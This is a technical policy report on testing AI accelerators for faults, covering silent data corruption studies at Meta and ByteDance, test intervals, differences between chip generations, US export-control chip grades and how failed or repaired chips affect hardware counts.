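A rule based on Guard would therefore treat a first failure as a reason to retest, and require a server's removal only after repeated failures under different conditions. It would also need the test's error rates, measured on servers whose condition was known from other checks, such as taking them apart or replacing components one by one.

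### Retests after an event or on a schedule

Guard retests a server after it behaves unusually or comes back from repair, not at regular intervals. Liu and colleagues chose this approach to limit the time spent on testing while checking suspect servers before they return to work. Running a two-hour sweep on each server every week would take 1.2% of the cluster's time.

Waiting for a warning sign also makes the retest more informative. In the 2% example, each routine sweep of the whole cluster tests a group in which 2% of servers are faulty. Testing only the servers that monitoring flags raises that share to 13%. If the retest had the same error rates as monitoring, and its errors were independent of monitoring's, 53% of the servers that failed it would be faulty.

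The drawback is that Guard retests a server only if monitoring detects a problem. A fault that causes silent data corruption may leave the server's speed unchanged, in which case Guard would not retest it. Monitoring also misses faults in idle servers, because Guard evaluates servers by their performance during training.

Microsoft's SuperBench, which Xiong and colleagues describe, estimates risk to decide when to test each server and which tests to run. A server's history helps with this estimate. On average, 719 hours passed between a server's first and second incidents, but only 152 hours between the 20th and 21st. Part of that fall may arise because only unreliable servers reach 20 incidents. In a simulation, choosing tests by risk reduced testing time by 92% compared with running the full set, and the time between incidents was slightly longer.

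A fixed testing schedule would be easier for a regulator to enforce than a rule that operators retest a server after every warning sign. An inspector can confirm an annual test from a dated record. To confirm that a server was retested after every warning, the inspector would also need the monitoring data, which the operator keeps, and the operator decides what counts as a warning.

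## How Meta repeats tests to find silent errors

Meta tests its whole fleet repeatedly, even when nothing seems wrong, to catch the silent errors that a system like Guard would miss. Meta's most detailed detection figures are for ordinary processors (CPUs), but in 2026 Meta and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, published new data on faulty GPUs.

### Why a chip can pass a test and later compute wrongly

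Silent errors depend on the data a chip is processing. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a faulty processor that correctly computes 3 times 5 but gets 10 for 3 times 4. That processor would pass a test that includes only 3 times 5.

No test can include every case. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of 32-bit numbers, and a circuit that multiplied a billion pairs a second would need 585 years to try them all. It would then have to repeat them all at other voltages, clock frequencies and temperatures, because a faulty chip may make mistakes only under some of these conditions.

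Chips also change with age. In one Meta experiment, engineers ran the same calculations on a device once a day. The device gave correct results for six months and then failed.

GPUs have similar faults. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters that had produced silent errors. One of them multiplied matrices incorrectly only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. When the researchers replayed the work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs produced errors every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

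Rare errors take many test runs to find, even with the right data. If a fault spoils a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* runs, which is 30,000 if *p* is 0.01% and 300 million for the rarest faults at ByteDance.

A machine can also run one job well and corrupt the next. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two language models trained on a cluster whose operators stress-test every server before admitting it. It reports that one faulty machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier training runs, because the numbers passing through those models were smaller.

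A GPU's own readings are little help in finding silent errors. Error-correcting codes protect its memory but not the circuits that do the arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues compared faulty GPUs with healthy ones and found nothing unusual in the faulty GPUs' clock frequencies or temperatures, and no link between memory-error counts and silent errors.

### How many devices are faulty

Meta estimates that one device in a thousand is faulty. That is a thousand times the older rate for soft errors, which are brief bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays.

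Meta's figure first came from CPUs, and Dixit and colleagues take it from an earlier Meta study, *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021). Meta's later article also applies the rate to accelerators and attributes the increase to denser silicon, but it doesn't give a separate count of faulty accelerators.

ByteDance's data suggest a rate of the same order for GPUs. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that checks on calculations during 35 million GPU-hours of training (about 4,000 GPU-years) found 13 faulty GPUs, or roughly three per 1,000 GPUs in a year. All of the GPUs had to pass strict stress tests before this training. The rate of new faults may be lower, because 13 of the 18 incidents came in the first half of the period, and some of the GPUs were probably already faulty when monitoring began.

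### Fleetscanner, Ripple and Hardware Sentinel

Meta uses three methods to find silent errors across its fleet.

Fleetscanner tests servers that are already out of use for an upgrade, a repair or a change of job. Meta has to move work off these servers anyway, so the test adds little disruption. Fleetscanner runs calculations with known answers and quarantines any server that gets one wrong. In 2022, Fleetscanner took five to six months to cover the fleet. Meta now reports that Fleetscanner covers it every 45 to 60 days.

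Ripple tests servers while they do live work, running test code alongside the normal programs for milliseconds to seconds at a time. Meta first had to measure how much this slowed each kind of program and adjust the tests accordingly. When engineers discover a new kind of fault, Ripple can test for it across the fleet within a couple of weeks.

Hardware Sentinel looks for patterns in the errors that applications raise, without running any tests, to identify errors that point to a particular processor core. Meta reports that it outperforms the testing methods by 41%, though the company does not say whether this means more faults found, faster detection or something else.

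Dixit and colleagues compared Fleetscanner and Ripple on one family of CPU defects, using about three years of data. Of the faults that either method found, both could find 70%, only Fleetscanner found 23%, and only Ripple found 7%. Ripple took 15 days to find the shared 70%, while Fleetscanner took about six months.

The faults that only Fleetscanner found show the value of longer tests. Its tests lasted about a minute on average, compared with 0.04 seconds for Ripple. But some faults appeared only when a processor switched rapidly between test code and normal work, and a long, continuous test missed them. Neither more frequent testing nor longer testing can therefore fully replace the other.

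Fleetscanner and Ripple used similar amounts of testing time. Fleetscanner ran for about 4 billion seconds over three years, or roughly 110 million a month, and Ripple ran for about 100 million a month. Fleetscanner needs the server to be out of use, so Meta combines it with maintenance.

These percentages leave out any fault that both methods missed, so the true coverage is lower. They may also not apply to accelerators. Meta runs its detection methods on AI servers as well as others, but the comparison covers only CPUs. Dixit and colleagues found that the split varied even between types of CPU defect.

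### Silent errors in a job on 32,000 GPUs

Meta's best data on accelerators come from a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues recorded 678 unexpected interruptions, an average of 2.3 a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server had eight GPUs, the job stopped about nine times a day. It still spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training.

Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. High-bandwidth memory caused the most, 155 (22.9%), followed by devices on the servers' internal PCIe connections, with 122 (18.0%). Faulty GPU computation had once been the top cause but had fallen to fourth, with 50 (7.4%). Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop to earlier fixes and the aggressive removal of malfunctioning GPUs.

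Larger jobs have more failures per server. The team's figure of one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs works out to about 6.4 failures per 1,000 servers per day, again assuming eight GPUs per server. That is nearly three times the rate in the smaller job.

Numerical errors, including silent corruption, caused 37 of the 678 interruptions. Meta's automatic systems handled many of the other failures well, but the numerical errors often needed manual investigation. Engineers eventually traced all 37 to seven servers. If Meta had identified and removed each server after its first error, it could have avoided 30 of the interruptions.

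At the CPU rate of one in a thousand, about 32 of the job's GPUs should have been faulty. Meta may have removed some of them in earlier tests, and others may have made errors too small to notice. These GPUs may also be faulty less often than CPUs.

### Finding the faulty server with a deterministic rerun

One way to find a faulty server is to repeat its work and see whether the result changes, but healthy GPUs don't always give the same result twice. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change between runs.

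Meta's engineers built a version of training that removes this variation. Every run uses the same data at each step. The engineers also switched off some optimised routines and the automatic choice of algorithms, so that each operation always gives the same output for the same input. The test runs on a single server for a fixed number of steps and saves a checkpoint. Healthy servers should produce identical checkpoints, so a server whose checkpoint differs may be faulty.

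The rerun can still miss a faulty server because, as Meta cautions, it confirms correct results only for one set of values and training inputs. An alternative is to divide the cluster in half, run a short training job on each half, and keep dividing the half that fails. With 4,000 servers this takes about 12 rounds, but it works only if the fault reappears in every round.

*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a related check that Meta uses on its AMD accelerators. The system replays calculations and compares checksums, which are short codes computed from the full results. When the results differ, it compares the GPUs in the server. A GPU whose results differ from all the others is probably faulty, and the system quarantines the whole server. Meta also runs this check during burn-in, where it catches more than twice as many silent errors as the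 vendor's health tool, though the number it misses is unknown.

ByteDance goes further and replays the job that went wrong, with the same model and data. Its system divides the cluster into two groups, gives both the same work, and compares the results. Training can resume without the suspect group within an hour, while engineers look for the faulty GPU separately. Making training repeatable changed the time per step by less than 0.01%, and the comparison added less than 4%.

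Zheng and colleagues also tried other methods on ByteDance's confirmed faulty GPUs.

| Method | Share of faulty GPUs found |
|---|---|
| Hardware Sentinel's approach, applied to GPUs | 17.5% |
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% |
| Watching for unusual training results | 25% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% |
| Checking the training software's internal values against limits | 50% |
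| Replaying the job that went wrong | 100% |

The 100% is an upper limit, because the list of confirmed faults could not include a GPU that every method missed. The low scores for the stress tests are more informative. Hardware Sentinel's approach did worst, so its good results at Meta may not carry over to GPUs. Zheng and colleagues explain that by the time a GPU's logs show abnormal behaviour, it is already too late.

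Lei and colleagues found a similar gap. They tested eight machines that had passed ByteDance's stress tests but later produced silent errors. The vendor's diagnostics, which take hours, caught two of the eight. Checks during ten training runs on each machine caught all eight. In normal use, these checks slowed training by 0.86%.

Checks during training also produce false positives. Lei and colleagues' system reported a mismatch that turned out to be a software bug. It also raised 21 less certain warnings, of which 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Six more came from one GPU whose fault no offline tool could reproduce. An operator can set such a GPU aside as a precaution, but a regulator would find it hard to prove it was faulty.

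### Which faults harm training

Operators rarely know exactly when a real fault began or which calculations it changed. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied real faulty servers that a cloud provider had removed from service, comparing them with healthy ones. Other researchers create faults deliberately, so they can choose the fault and compare the result with a fault-free run.

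*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated defects in the circuits of an Nvidia H100 and recorded the wrong values that escaped the chip's error detection. The study then inserted these error patterns into 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models. Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with a model whose prediction quality was within 1% of normal.

The outcome depended on the number format. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 covers a wider range of values with less precision, and FP8 uses only 8 bits. The table shows the results for the smaller model.

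| Number format | No clear effect | Worse model | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

A crash is expensive, but the operator knows about it. In some of the other runs, the training loss, which measures the model's prediction errors, looked normal while the model's parameters moved steadily away from those of the clean run. Some of these models did worse on language tests afterwards. In ByteDance's clusters, only three of the 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues recorded caused a visible training failure.

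The damage silent errors do to training depends heavily on how often they occur. Tyagi and colleagues found no measurable loss of prediction quality when a fault was active in 1% of training steps or fewer. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reports a similar result from inserting errors into matrix multiplications on a single GPU. The final loss was 7.38 with errors in every step, 4.77 with errors in one step out of ten, and 4.30 with errors in one step out of a thousand, the same as in clean runs.

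The faults that are hardest to detect may often be the least harmful, but a rare error can still be very large, like the one in Meta's two-trillion-parameter model.

The size of an error depends on which bits are wrong. Altenbernd and colleagues saw measurable harm only from errors in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, exponent bits were the least likely to flip. Most bit flips would therefore cause small errors, which are easy to miss and often do little damage.

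The two training studies differ on where faults do the most harm. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates corrections to the model's parameters. Altenbernd and colleagues found that the forward pass was fairly robust and that serious harm came from the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found serious harm from both, but little from errors in the final corrections. They averaged the corrections across 16 GPUs, which dilutes an error on any one of them. Altenbernd and colleagues used one GPU, so an error was not diluted. This difference in setup may explain why the results differ for the backward pass, but not for the forward pass. *TrainSDC* (2026) also studies the two passes separately and proposes different protection for each.

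### Why stress tests miss these faults

A stress test can find a fault only if its calculations use the faulty circuit. Tung and colleagues used 63 small test programs in their simulations. For one typical program, they discarded 78% of the possible fault locations because the program's inputs could not exercise them.

Many GPU stress tests mostly multiply large matrices. Matrix multiplication was the first operation to show an error in only 17.3% of the faulty GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied. The rest first failed in other operations, such as those that normalise values or move data to the right part of a model. The team examined four GPUs with matrix errors more closely. All four gave correct results in both 16-bit formats, so a matrix test that used only those formats would have missed their faults.

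More detailed monitoring doesn't always help either. When Zheng and colleagues added detailed measurements to the calculations on two faulty GPUs, the error rates fell, probably because the measurements changed the timing of the work.

Simulation can show what a particular fault does to a particular model and whether a particular test would detect it, but not how many real chips have that fault or when it will appear. Tung and colleagues simulated circuit points stuck permanently at 0 or 1, which leaves out faults that depend on timing. Tyagi and colleagues allowed only one faulty GPU at a time. The models in the training studies had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately inserted errors more often than they occur in practice.

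Detection rates measured on simulated faults may also be wrong for real hardware. Checking internal values against limits found 50% of ByteDance's faulty GPUs but only 33% of the faults that Zheng and colleagues inserted artificially. A regulator that approved a test based only on simulated faults would not know how often the test misses real faults.

### How often to test

In ByteDance's records, burn-in caught 25% of silent error cases before the GPUs entered service. Another 25% appeared in the first two months, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to gradual wear, and found that the error rate usually rises once a GPU begins to fail. These percentages are rough because they come from only 23 GPUs, and some faults may have started well before anyone noticed them.

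Testing more often reduces the number of faulty GPUs that go undetected. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 GPUs and 30 of them develop a fault each year, which is about the rate in ByteDance's data. If the operator runs a perfect test every *T* years, each fault goes unnoticed for an average of *T*/2 years, so the cluster has an average of 30 × *T*/2 undetected faulty GPUs. That is 15 with a yearly test, 2.5 with a test every 60 days and 0.6 with a test every 15 days.

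Real tests miss many faults, and this matters more than the interval between tests. If a test can trigger only 30% of faults, as with the diagnostic tools that Zheng and colleagues tried, 21 of the 30 new faulty GPUs will pass no matter how often the operator repeats it. Changing the data, number formats and operations between tests would probably find more faults than running the same test every week.

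The evidence supports a full test about every two months, starting within two months of installation and continuing past the first year. This matches Meta's interval of 45 to 60 days, and a two-hour test every 60 days would take only 0.14% of a cluster's time. But the evidence for this exact interval is weak, because none of these studies compared different intervals on accelerators. One faulty GPU can ruin weeks of work in a long training run, so operators of such runs also need checks on the calculations themselves.

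A certificate at purchase would show only that a chip gave correct answers to certain calculations, under certain conditions, on one day. ByteDance's burn-in missed three-quarters of the GPUs that the company later confirmed as faulty. A later certificate could be misleading too. After a diagnostic tool found a memory fault in one GPU, Lei and colleagues restarted it and it passed every offline test, but the same fault returned a month later.

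## How consumer cards, established data-centre chips and new systems differ under test

Amazon, Meta and Reflection each chose tests for hardware they own and know well. A government standard would have to cover everything from a graphics card in a home computer to a rack of 72 linked GPUs. A few requirements, such as calculating correctly, could apply to all of it, but most limits on speed, temperature and error counts would suit one model and give misleading results on another.

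### Three grades of hardware

The table compares a gaming card, two data-centre GPUs that have been in use for years, and a recent system that Nvidia builds as a whole rack.

| | RTX 4090 | A100 and H100 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Ordinary graphics memory | High-bandwidth memory | High-bandwidth memory |
| Error correction in that memory | Optional | Standard | Standard |
| Links between GPUs | Through the computer's PCIe slots | NVLink within a server | NVLink across the rack |
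| Cooling | Fans on the card | The server's fans or liquid | Liquid |
| Key for proving identity to outsiders | No | H100 only | Yes |
| Smallest useful unit to test | Card | Server | Rack |

A tester can find memory errors in a card's own records only if error correction is on. Data-centre GPUs store extra bits with their data, which lets the memory repair one flipped bit and detect two. On the RTX 4090, the owner has to switch error correction on. A limit on reported memory errors would therefore favour cards that do not detect them. An inspector would have to run a pattern test on such a card's memory to test it fairly.

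Fault codes need interpretation too. Nvidia's driver reports faults as numbered XID codes. Code 48 means that two bits flipped together, and code 79 means that the server has lost contact with the GPU. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) uses XID codes to study failures, but excludes codes 13 and 43 because they usually come from the user's program. A standard that counted every code would fail working chips because of software errors.

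Nvidia wrote its main diagnostic suite, DCGM, for data-centre GPUs. Gaming cards would need other software, such as the stress test GPU-Burn, which missed most of ByteDance's faulty GPUs.

Each H100 also contains a unique key that can sign a statement about the chip's identity and firmware. A government check that relied on this key would not work on A100s or gaming cards, so an inspector would have to use serial numbers for those.

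A test is more likely to wrongly fail a unit that contains more GPUs. Suppose a test wrongly fails 1% of healthy GPUs, independently of one another, and one failed GPU fails the whole unit. The test would fail 1% of healthy cards, 8% of healthy eight-GPU servers and 52% of healthy 72-GPU racks. To wrongly fail only 1% of racks, it could wrongly fail no more than about one healthy GPU in 7,000. It would be easier to let the owner replace or retest the failed part and keep the rest of the rack in service. Testing each GPU alone isn't enough, though, because the links between the GPUs can also fail. This is one reason Reflection tests whole GB300 racks.

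### A100s and H100s on the Delta supercomputer

Cui and colleagues compared two generations of GPU on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. They collected fault logs from 448 A100s over 895 days and from 608 H100s over 146 days, ending in March 2025. The A100s had 40 GB of memory each, and the H100s had 96 GB. Each H100 shared a module with a CPU, in a product Nvidia calls the GH200. They counted identical messages from one GPU within five seconds as a single error.

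The table converts the study's counts into yearly rates.

| Error | Per 100 A100s per year | Per 100 H100s per year |
|---|---|---|
| Memory error that the hardware could not correct | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| Failed attempt to replace a bad memory row | 0 | 3.3 |
| GPU system processor (GSP) | 351 | 1.2 |
| NVLink | 175 | 0 |
| Communication with the power-management unit | 7.0 | 0 |
| Lost contact with the GPU | 0.9 | 0 |
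| Memory management unit (MMU) | 807 | 714 |

The H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the A100s. An H100 ran for an average of 88,768 hours between these errors, compared with 283,271 hours for an A100. Most of the difference comes from the H100 having 2.4 times as much memory. Per gigabyte, its error rate was only about a third higher.

These rates are based on 34 errors for the A100s and 24 for the H100s. If the errors were independent, the 95% range for the difference per GPU would be about 1.9 to 5.4 times, so that difference is probably real. The range per gigabyte would be about 0.8 to 2.2 times, so that difference could be chance. But the errors may not be independent. The two H100 failures that Cui and colleagues describe in detail happened on the same server, five days apart. The first put the server out of use for 19 hours and the second for two minutes.

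Both models can replace up to 512 bad memory rows with spare ones. The study suggests that this is too few for the H100's larger memory, and attributes eight failed replacements to a lack of spare rows. But it recorded only 16 successful replacements across all 608 H100s, too few to use up the 512 spares on even one GPU. A smaller limit within each section of memory could explain the failures. Either way, a threshold based on the total number of replaced rows could pass a GPU that can no longer replace some bad rows.

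Recovery systems kept the H100s usable after 92% of uncorrectable memory errors, according to the study's analysis of how errors spread, though in a third of all cases they did so by ending the affected job. The study also counted 19 memory errors that the H100s failed to contain. That is hard to reconcile with a failure rate of 8% among 24 errors, or about two failures, unless a few faults produced repeated reports.

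Outside memory, the H100s did much better than the A100s. The GSP, a small processor on the GPU that takes over some of the driver's work, caused 3,857 errors on the A100s and three on the H100s. More than 99% of the A100 errors left the GPU needing a reset, and 99% came without any earlier error as a warning. Delta's engineers noticed them mostly during heavy machine-learning benchmarks, so a stress test might have triggered some in advance. The result would depend on the settings, because an owner can switch the GSP off, as Amazon's cloud division recommends for stability.

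Some of the zeros in the H100 column are stronger evidence of a difference from the A100s than others. At the A100s' rate, the H100s would have lost contact with the server only about twice in 146 days, so a count of zero could easily be chance. But they would have had about 425 NVLink errors. Cui and colleagues attribute the lack of NVLink errors to better hardware and drivers, but suspect that Nvidia may also have changed how the system logs them.

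NVLink errors also show that testing cards individually is not enough in a server that links them. Of the 1,922 NVLink errors on A100s, 42% affected two or more GPUs. About half of the NVLink errors that occurred during users' jobs ended in a failed job.

MMU errors were the most common kind on both models, making up about 60% of the errors on A100s and 95% on H100s. Faulty hardware or drivers can cause them, but so can a program that tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access. A limit on total errors would therefore mostly measure the quality of the users' programs.

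Despite these differences, servers with A100s were available 99.4% of the time and those with H100s 99.3%. A legal minimum for availability would treat the two models the same, but an operator would need to test the H100s more carefully for memory faults and the A100s for GSP and link faults.

Delta's operators replaced four A100s that would not start and two H100s with memory faults. That is about 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s per year, but six replacements are too few for a firm comparison.

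The effects of chip generation are also hard to separate from those of system age. The H100 logs cover only the first months of that system's operation, while the A100 logs cover almost two and a half years, so some of the H100s' memory errors may be early failures that would become rarer with time. The close connection between CPU and GPU in the GH200 may also have prevented faults that still occur in H100s in ordinary servers.

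### Accelerators in their first months

New products are also harder to test, because neither the maker nor the operator yet knows all the ways they fail. Microsoft's *SIGMA* describes a cluster of more than 1,600 early-life accelerators that averaged 5.52 disruptions a day when first deployed. Jobs using more than 1,440 of them ran for a median of 2.67 hours before failing.

That is up to 3.5 disruptions a day per 1,000 accelerators. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had about 0.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 GPUs, assuming eight GPUs per server. The two companies may count different events, but that alone is unlikely to explain a more than tenfold gap.

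Many faults on the new hardware had no defined error code. Some appeared as vague system errors, and others made the job hang. Alert systems designed for mature hardware often missed them, and engineers had to read logs and compare measurements by hand. A legal test based on a fixed list of fault codes would also be prone to missing such faults.

Microsoft's team introduced validation after many jobs had failed within 20 minutes of starting. It has a comprehensive version and a quick one, so the operator can test often without running the full set every time.

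The time needed to return a faulty server in the cluster to use fell from 116 hours to 12, and the average time to recover a job fell from 2.5 hours to less than 10 minutes. By July 2025, a job on 2,048 accelerators had run for more than 79 hours without interruption. But validation was only one of the changes, as the team also automated fault detection, job recovery and repairs, and the maker's software was changing at the same time.

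The software sometimes gave wrong results. *SIGMA* lists an error in the maker's version of flash attention, a fast method for one of the main calculations in a language model. The error took four days to diagnose. Bugs of this kind can make every healthy accelerator give the same wrong answer, so comparing accelerators with one another, as Meta does with checksums, would not reveal them. Checking against a reference answer would, but every unit in the cluster would fail. An inspector who saw a whole cluster fail would need to test it again with different software before blaming the chips.

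### How US export law grades chips

US export law classifies chips by their design, regardless of their condition. The main control-list entry for AI chips is 3A090, whose text appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The entry uses total processing performance (TPP), a measure of theoretical peak computing power; performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip; and whether the chip is "designed or marketed for use in datacenters".

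| TPP | For data centres | Not for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Covered | Covered, but licence exceptions may apply |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | Covered if performance density is high enough | Not covered |
| Below 1,600 | Not covered | Not covered |

Nvidia sells the RTX 4090 to gamers, but the card's TPP of about 5,285 puts it in the top row. Slower gaming cards fall outside the entry even if someone installs thousands of them in a data centre, because the test depends on how the maker designed and marketed the chip.

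The original 2022 rule also used the speed of a chip's links. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the bureau dropped that measure a year later and added performance density, so that buyers could not get around the limit by using more small chips. Entry 3A090 therefore has no criterion for the links that cause many failures in a cluster.

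The bureau changed the related rules again on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for more countries and for some data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely. It also withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government had never enforced. The withdrawal removes two of the licence exceptions in the 2025 text, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes changes to how chip factories must classify their products, but none to the performance limits or the exemption for slower consumer chips, so both appear to remain in force.

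Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under the strictest part of 3A090 and is meant for data centres. Under the 2025 text, they could overcome the presumption with a datasheet from an approved or authorised designer. The factory or an approved packaging company could also attest that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, with higher limits in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The November rule removes the transistor routes for designers based in, or owned from, certain countries, as National Law Review explains. None of these routes requires running the chip. Because TPP is a theoretical peak, a worn-out or faulty H100 has the same legal grade as a new one.

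Chips in the same legal category can have very different error rates, as the A100 and H100 show. Both exceed a TPP of 4,800, so they belong to the same part of 3A090. Under the November rule, a data centre needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. It would take about 2,400 A100s to reach the same total. At Delta's error rates, each group would have about 74 uncorrectable memory errors a year, but the A100s would have about 8,400 GSP errors and the H100s about nine. An inspector who set the same GSP error limit for both groups, because the law treats their computing power as equal, would learn almost nothing about which H100s were faulty.

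A reliability test that covered only export-controlled chips would leave out slower accelerators that fail just as often. Governments may still want to use export-control status to decide which chips to test, because the legal category already exists. Malaysia plans to use it for a different purpose, making data centres declare only the GPUs under US export controls, as The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports. That scope makes sense for finding chips that smugglers might divert.

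### Common and model-specific thresholds

A single standard could set the test method and a few basic requirements, and leave most of the numbers to a separate list for each accelerator model.

| What the test checks | Could be the same for all | Must be set for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | No unexplained wrong answers | Reference answers, number formats and allowed rounding |
| Memory | Known patterns come back unchanged | Limits on corrected errors and replaced rows |
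| Speed | A minimum share of the rated speed | The rated speed, temperature and power settings |
| Links | Every declared link works | Link speeds, and whether to test a server or a rack |
| Fault reports | An unexplained fault leads to a retest | Which codes count, and how many |

A minimum share of rated speed, one of the common requirements, would not affect all models equally, because speed varies more among healthy GPUs of some models than of others. The list would have to set the share low enough for the most variable model or set it separately for each one.

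The list would also need regular revision. Limits based on a product's first months could be too loose once the maker has fixed the early faults, and a new driver can remove one kind of error or change how the system reports it. For a new accelerator, a regulator could start by requiring operators to run the tests and report the results, and set pass marks only after seeing how healthy units behave. *SIGMA* suggests that the first few months are too early for fixed limits, although testing before each job is most useful then.

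The case for requiring tests of consumer cards in home computers is weak, because a faulty card usually affects one person and inspectors would have to find millions of owners. But in a large cluster of gaming cards, one bad card can delay or spoil work on all the others. A reliability rule would therefore work better if it depended on how many accelerators work together rather than on how they were marketed.

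## What happens to chips that fail: repair, return and replacement

When an operator removes a server for good, some of the accelerators inside may still work. The owner can repair them, return them to the maker, sell them or destroy them. A regulator that counts chips needs to know which of these happened, because another owner may later use a chip that was reported as dead.

### Finding the part that failed

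A fault elsewhere in a server can look like a dead GPU. *GPU Hardware Failure*, by the server builder Exxact, lists motherboards, slots and power supplies among the common causes, along with driver and firmware problems.

Engineers usually isolate the fault by swapping parts. Nvidia's *RMA Process* (2023), an older guide to returning GPU cards, advises owners to check the power cables, then remove and reinstall the card. If that doesn't help, they should try a working card in the same computer and the suspect card in another one. If the fault recurs in the second computer, the card is probably the cause.

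Some returned hardware turns out to work. Exxact's *No Trouble Found RMA* counts 135 returns that ended without the company finding a defect, but does not give the total number of returns. Some faults appeared only with the customer's own software or after several days of running. Others came from wrong settings, or disappeared when someone reconnected a cable or shipped the machine. Exxact usually sends such hardware back unchanged.

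Hardware can pass a test and still be faulty, as ByteDance's silent errors showed. If a GPU passes Nvidia's return test but the owner still considers it faulty, the 2023 guide requires evidence that the failure stays with that card when it is moved.

### When Nvidia accepts a return

Nvidia uses a program called Field Diagnostic to decide whether a GPU qualifies for return. According to Nvidia's *GPU Node Triage*, owners usually need to run it before a return can start, and should ask the system's seller when and how to do so.

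Many errors don't lead to a chip being returned or replaced. If two bits flip together and the GPU then records a memory repair, the operator only needs to let current work finish and reset the GPU. If no repair follows, the operator should run Field Diagnostic. For many link errors, the operator should first check the connections.

Nvidia's *RMA Policy* allows a GPU to be returned for a memory fault only if the GPU has set a flag for a failed row repair and Field Diagnostic confirms the fault. The GPU sets the flag when a ninth row in one bank (a section of its memory) needs replacing, when a row it has already replaced fails again, or after 512 replacements in total. The limit of eight replacements per bank may explain the failed repairs on Delta's H100s.

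One GPU in a 504-GPU cluster had 254 repaired memory rows and was still under the overall limit, but another GPU could qualify for replacement after a single row failed twice.

The limits for the GPU's on-chip cache are lower. A flag is set when one bank has more than four distinct uncorrectable errors, or more than two if that part of the cache has stronger error correction.

Some GPUs can be repaired without going back to Nvidia. On certain Hopper models, the diagnostics run before a return can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel, after which the GPU works normally. Newer Blackwell GPUs try to switch to a spare channel when a third row in one memory bank needs replacing. The Hopper repair changes the measurements that software uses to confirm that a GPU is genuine and unaltered. Nvidia warns that older drivers do not recognise this change and report a mismatch. An inspector using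 an older driver could therefore mistake the repair for tampering.

### How failed chips distort a count

Suppose a government registers 100,000 H100s and their owners replace 0.8% of them each year, the rate on Delta. After five years, the owners have received 4,000 replacements. If they destroyed or returned every failed chip, there are still 100,000 in use. If they kept the failed chips and repaired half of them, there are 102,000. The extra 2,000 would have more than two and a half times the computing power above which a data centre serving Chinese companies now needs a US licence.

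An owner could also report a working chip as failed, either to hide it or by mistake. In the earlier example based on Guard's error rates, a ban after one failed test removed 976 GPUs in healthy servers. Anyone who bought those GPUs as scrap would get working hardware.

Repairers can also build one working card from two broken ones, for example by moving the good GPU from a card with a faulty power circuit to the board of a card with a faulty GPU. A register that had written off both cards would not include the rebuilt one, and the serial number on the board might no longer identify the chip mounted on it.

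### The repair of banned chips in China

The trade in repairing banned Nvidia chips shows that failed accelerators do return to service. The United States barred sales of the A100 and H100 to China in September 2022. In July 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen small Chinese companies were repairing these chips, an estimate from two of those companies, both in Shenzhen (*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

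One of the two had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 a month and has a room for 256 servers, where it tests repaired chips in conditions like those in its customers' data centres. It charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. The other, a former GPU rental business, can repair up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of the original price.

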